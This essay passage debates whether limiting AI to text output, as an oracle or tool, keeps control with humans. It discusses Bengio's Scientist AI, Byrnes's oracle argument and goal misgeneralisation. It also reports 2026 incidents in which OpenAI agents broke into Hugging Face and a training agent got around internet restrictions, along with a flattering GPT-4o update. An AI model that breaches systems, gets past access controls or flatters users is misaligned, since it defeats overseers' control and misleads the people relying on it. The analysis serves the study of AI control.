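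A model that picks the right procedure half the time does far better, with a probability of 0.45. But if an aim requires five such results in a row, the probability is 0.45⁵, or about 2%. Lack of competence therefore limits a model's ability to achieve a particular aim much more than it limits the total amount of its effects. A model with wide reach but little competence has scattered effects. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users is a fair example, because it reached a very large audience but didn't advance anyone's plan.

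A wide action space is only part of what people fear about losing control of AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) warns of an irreversible loss of human control over AI agents and describes how a system could end up with an aim nobody wanted. Its developers might specify the goal badly, or the system might learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

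Losing control of a model confined to chat would require the model to have an aim of that kind and keep it across many separate conversations. The model would also need to predict which texts would serve the aim, and to get reports on whether they had. People would have to be unable to stop using the model, or fail to see in time that they should. The experiments on wrong answers don't test any of this, because Shaw and Nave planted the errors, which served no aim of the chatbot's.

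The inability to stop may be the easiest of these conditions to underestimate. A hospital that has dismissed its schedulers can still switch off the chatbot that drafts its rotas, but it may have nobody left who knows how to write them.

### Tools, oracles and the pull towards agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that developers could build advanced AI as a "tool" instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A tool AI would likewise produce results and leave people to decide what to do with them.

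In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw safety advantages in an oracle, a system restricted to answering questions, but he didn't think the restriction would make it harmless. An oracle could give enormous power to whoever asked the questions, and that person might use it badly. The effects would then be large even though a human remained fully in charge. Bostrom also warned that a sufficiently powerful search for solutions could turn up plans that its users never intended.

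Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, objected in 2016 that people would not be content with tools. Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, summarises the objection as a coordination problem. An AI system that can take actions does more, better and faster, so building one will be profitable even if a safe oracle already exists.

Gwern's objection supports part of the case for small effects. If a model could do just as much through people, nobody would gain by letting it act directly. Programmers seem to have moved from chat windows to coding agents, which supports his objection.

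Byrnes drew the opposite conclusion from the coordination argument. He assumed, for the sake of discussion, that researchers knew how to build oracles that always answered honestly and without manipulation. He argued that someone will always be able to gain by building something more powerful and less safe, however safe the existing design is. Society will therefore have to forbid something eventually, and it might as well stop at oracles, which could already help people develop new technology and think more clearly.

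He also thought that a line drawn there would be easier to enforce than a rule about how cautious an agent must be, which would be vague. A rule that AI systems may only "output pixels onto a screen" is simple, and outside auditors would have some chance of checking it.

One reader of the essay took the rule literally and objected that a system that changes pixels also changes the nerve signals of whoever is looking at them. The same reader doubted that anybody knew how to build an oracle that wasn't secretly an agent, an assumption Byrnes had made without arguing for it. Another reader warned that humans who are technically still in the loop may make little difference in practice. In high-frequency trading, for instance, removing the person is an advantage because the system reacts faster.

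The rule about pixels has merits, but it limits what the system does, and the size of the effects depends on what people do next. For example, Byrnes answered the worry that oracles would be too weak by suggesting that people could ask an oracle how to build a better oracle or design a safe agent, and then build it themselves. If that worked, the effect would be among the largest that any text could have.

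In 2022 Byrnes added a note to the essay warning that it was old, contained some errors and was "certainly not reflective" of his current thinking. He didn't specify in the note which parts he had given up. He had marked the essay as low-confidence from the start, so it is better to judge its arguments one at a time than to treat it as his settled view.

### Whether acting on an answer makes the system an agent

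Bengio and colleagues propose a more specific design than Karnofsky's tool. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that develops theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Its training would reward understanding and give it no goals to achieve in the world. They argue that understanding is inherently safer than acting.

They also recognise that answers can have effects through people. An election forecast might change how people vote, so they suggest having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. They accept that someone could turn the system into an agent by asking what to do to reach a goal and then reporting what happened after each action. A user who keeps returning to a chatbot with results does much the same thing on a smaller scale.

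Commenters on their announcement disagreed sharply about this. One wrote that if you plan to act on the system's advice in any way, "then it's an agent." Another replied that agency depends on how developers train a system, not on how people use it. On this view, powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to bring about certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them, whereas an oracle's answers are selected for something like truth, whatever the user does afterwards.

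Suppose the tenant reads the radiator instructions and decides not to bother. A system selected for getting the room warm would produce a different message, perhaps a more alarming one, while a system selected for true answers would give the same instructions if she asked the same question again. Both can change the room's temperature through her, but only the first works against her decision.

Critics in the discussion thought the paper made the distinction too sharp. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone makes the moves it rates best, without any change to the program. One commenter asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could exert pressure on the world when a person requests code for a robot and installs whatever comes back. Nobody in the discussion settled the question.

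The paper's defender preferred to think of a spectrum. At one end is a system trained over years on something like a company's share price, with many actions and observations every second. At the other is a system whose training score depends only on its outputs, not on their effects. He placed the reinforcement learning used for current language models between the two. Another commenter suggested that systems trained with less agency may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power could bring back some of the agency.

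The defender seems right that selection for outcomes is the dangerous property, but this does little to support the argument from confinement. The Scientist AI proposal is about how training selects a model's output, and confinement only restricts where that output goes. A chatbot confined to text can still have been trained on people's reactions, as the flattering version of GPT-4o was. So even if an ideal oracle would be safe, it doesn't follow that the chatbots people use now are.

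### What direct access to tools adds

A reader asked Byrnes whether a voice assistant such as Siri would cross the line from oracle to agent if it could call the hospital as well as give the weather forecast. Byrnes said it definitely would. Yet a chatbot that writes "call an ambulance" can lead to the same call if someone reads the message and picks up the phone.

Speed is the easiest difference to measure. If a task takes 50 steps and a person needs two minutes to carry out and report each one, the task takes an hour and 40 minutes. An agent that needs five seconds a step finishes in just over four minutes. The agent in Anthropic's robot dog experiments was also faster, though it ran on a better model than the people had. A faster agent can try more things before anyone checks on it.

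Tools also let a system continue without being asked. In a chat, a bored or suspicious user ends the project by closing the window. An agent can try a second and third approach after the first fails, even while the person who started it is asleep.

The largest change is that the person loses their veto. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only about a fifth of wrong answers in the first experiment, but when an agent acts without approval, people can't reject any of its mistakes beforehand. When an agent asks for approval, the person can still veto its actions, but this helps only if they read the request. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands probably reads the next one less carefully.

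Removing the person also limits the system. Nobody is there to rework a step that can't be done, as the human scientists did in the laboratory projects. An agent on a laptop can send 1,000 emails quickly, but it can't turn a radiator valve. Direct access therefore adds most to digital tasks, while a person is still the better actuator for many physical ones.

### The pause at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI twice treated models that could use tools differently from models that could only produce text. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier-model inference in its research clusters after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it. The pause applied to work that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

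In September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and evaluation, along with "inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models", according to a company statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Read literally, that wording doesn't cover inference without tools, so OpenAI's staff could have kept exchanging plain text with the same models, though it doesn't establish that they did. OpenAI described the end of the pause as resuming "internal inference", without mentioning tools, so the pause may have been broader in practice.

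Nothing in these statements suggests that the pause stopped customers from chatting. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, distinguishes the research settings the company had been securing from those in which customers use its released models.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date for training and reports that the company first tightened security and barred internet access.

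OpenAI's choice to cut off tools makes sense because an agent with network access can act before anyone has read its output. But the choice is weak evidence that text alone is safe, because the company was responding to a fault in its network controls. Such a fault would be a reason to cut off tools whether or not people were doing anything risky with the model's answers.
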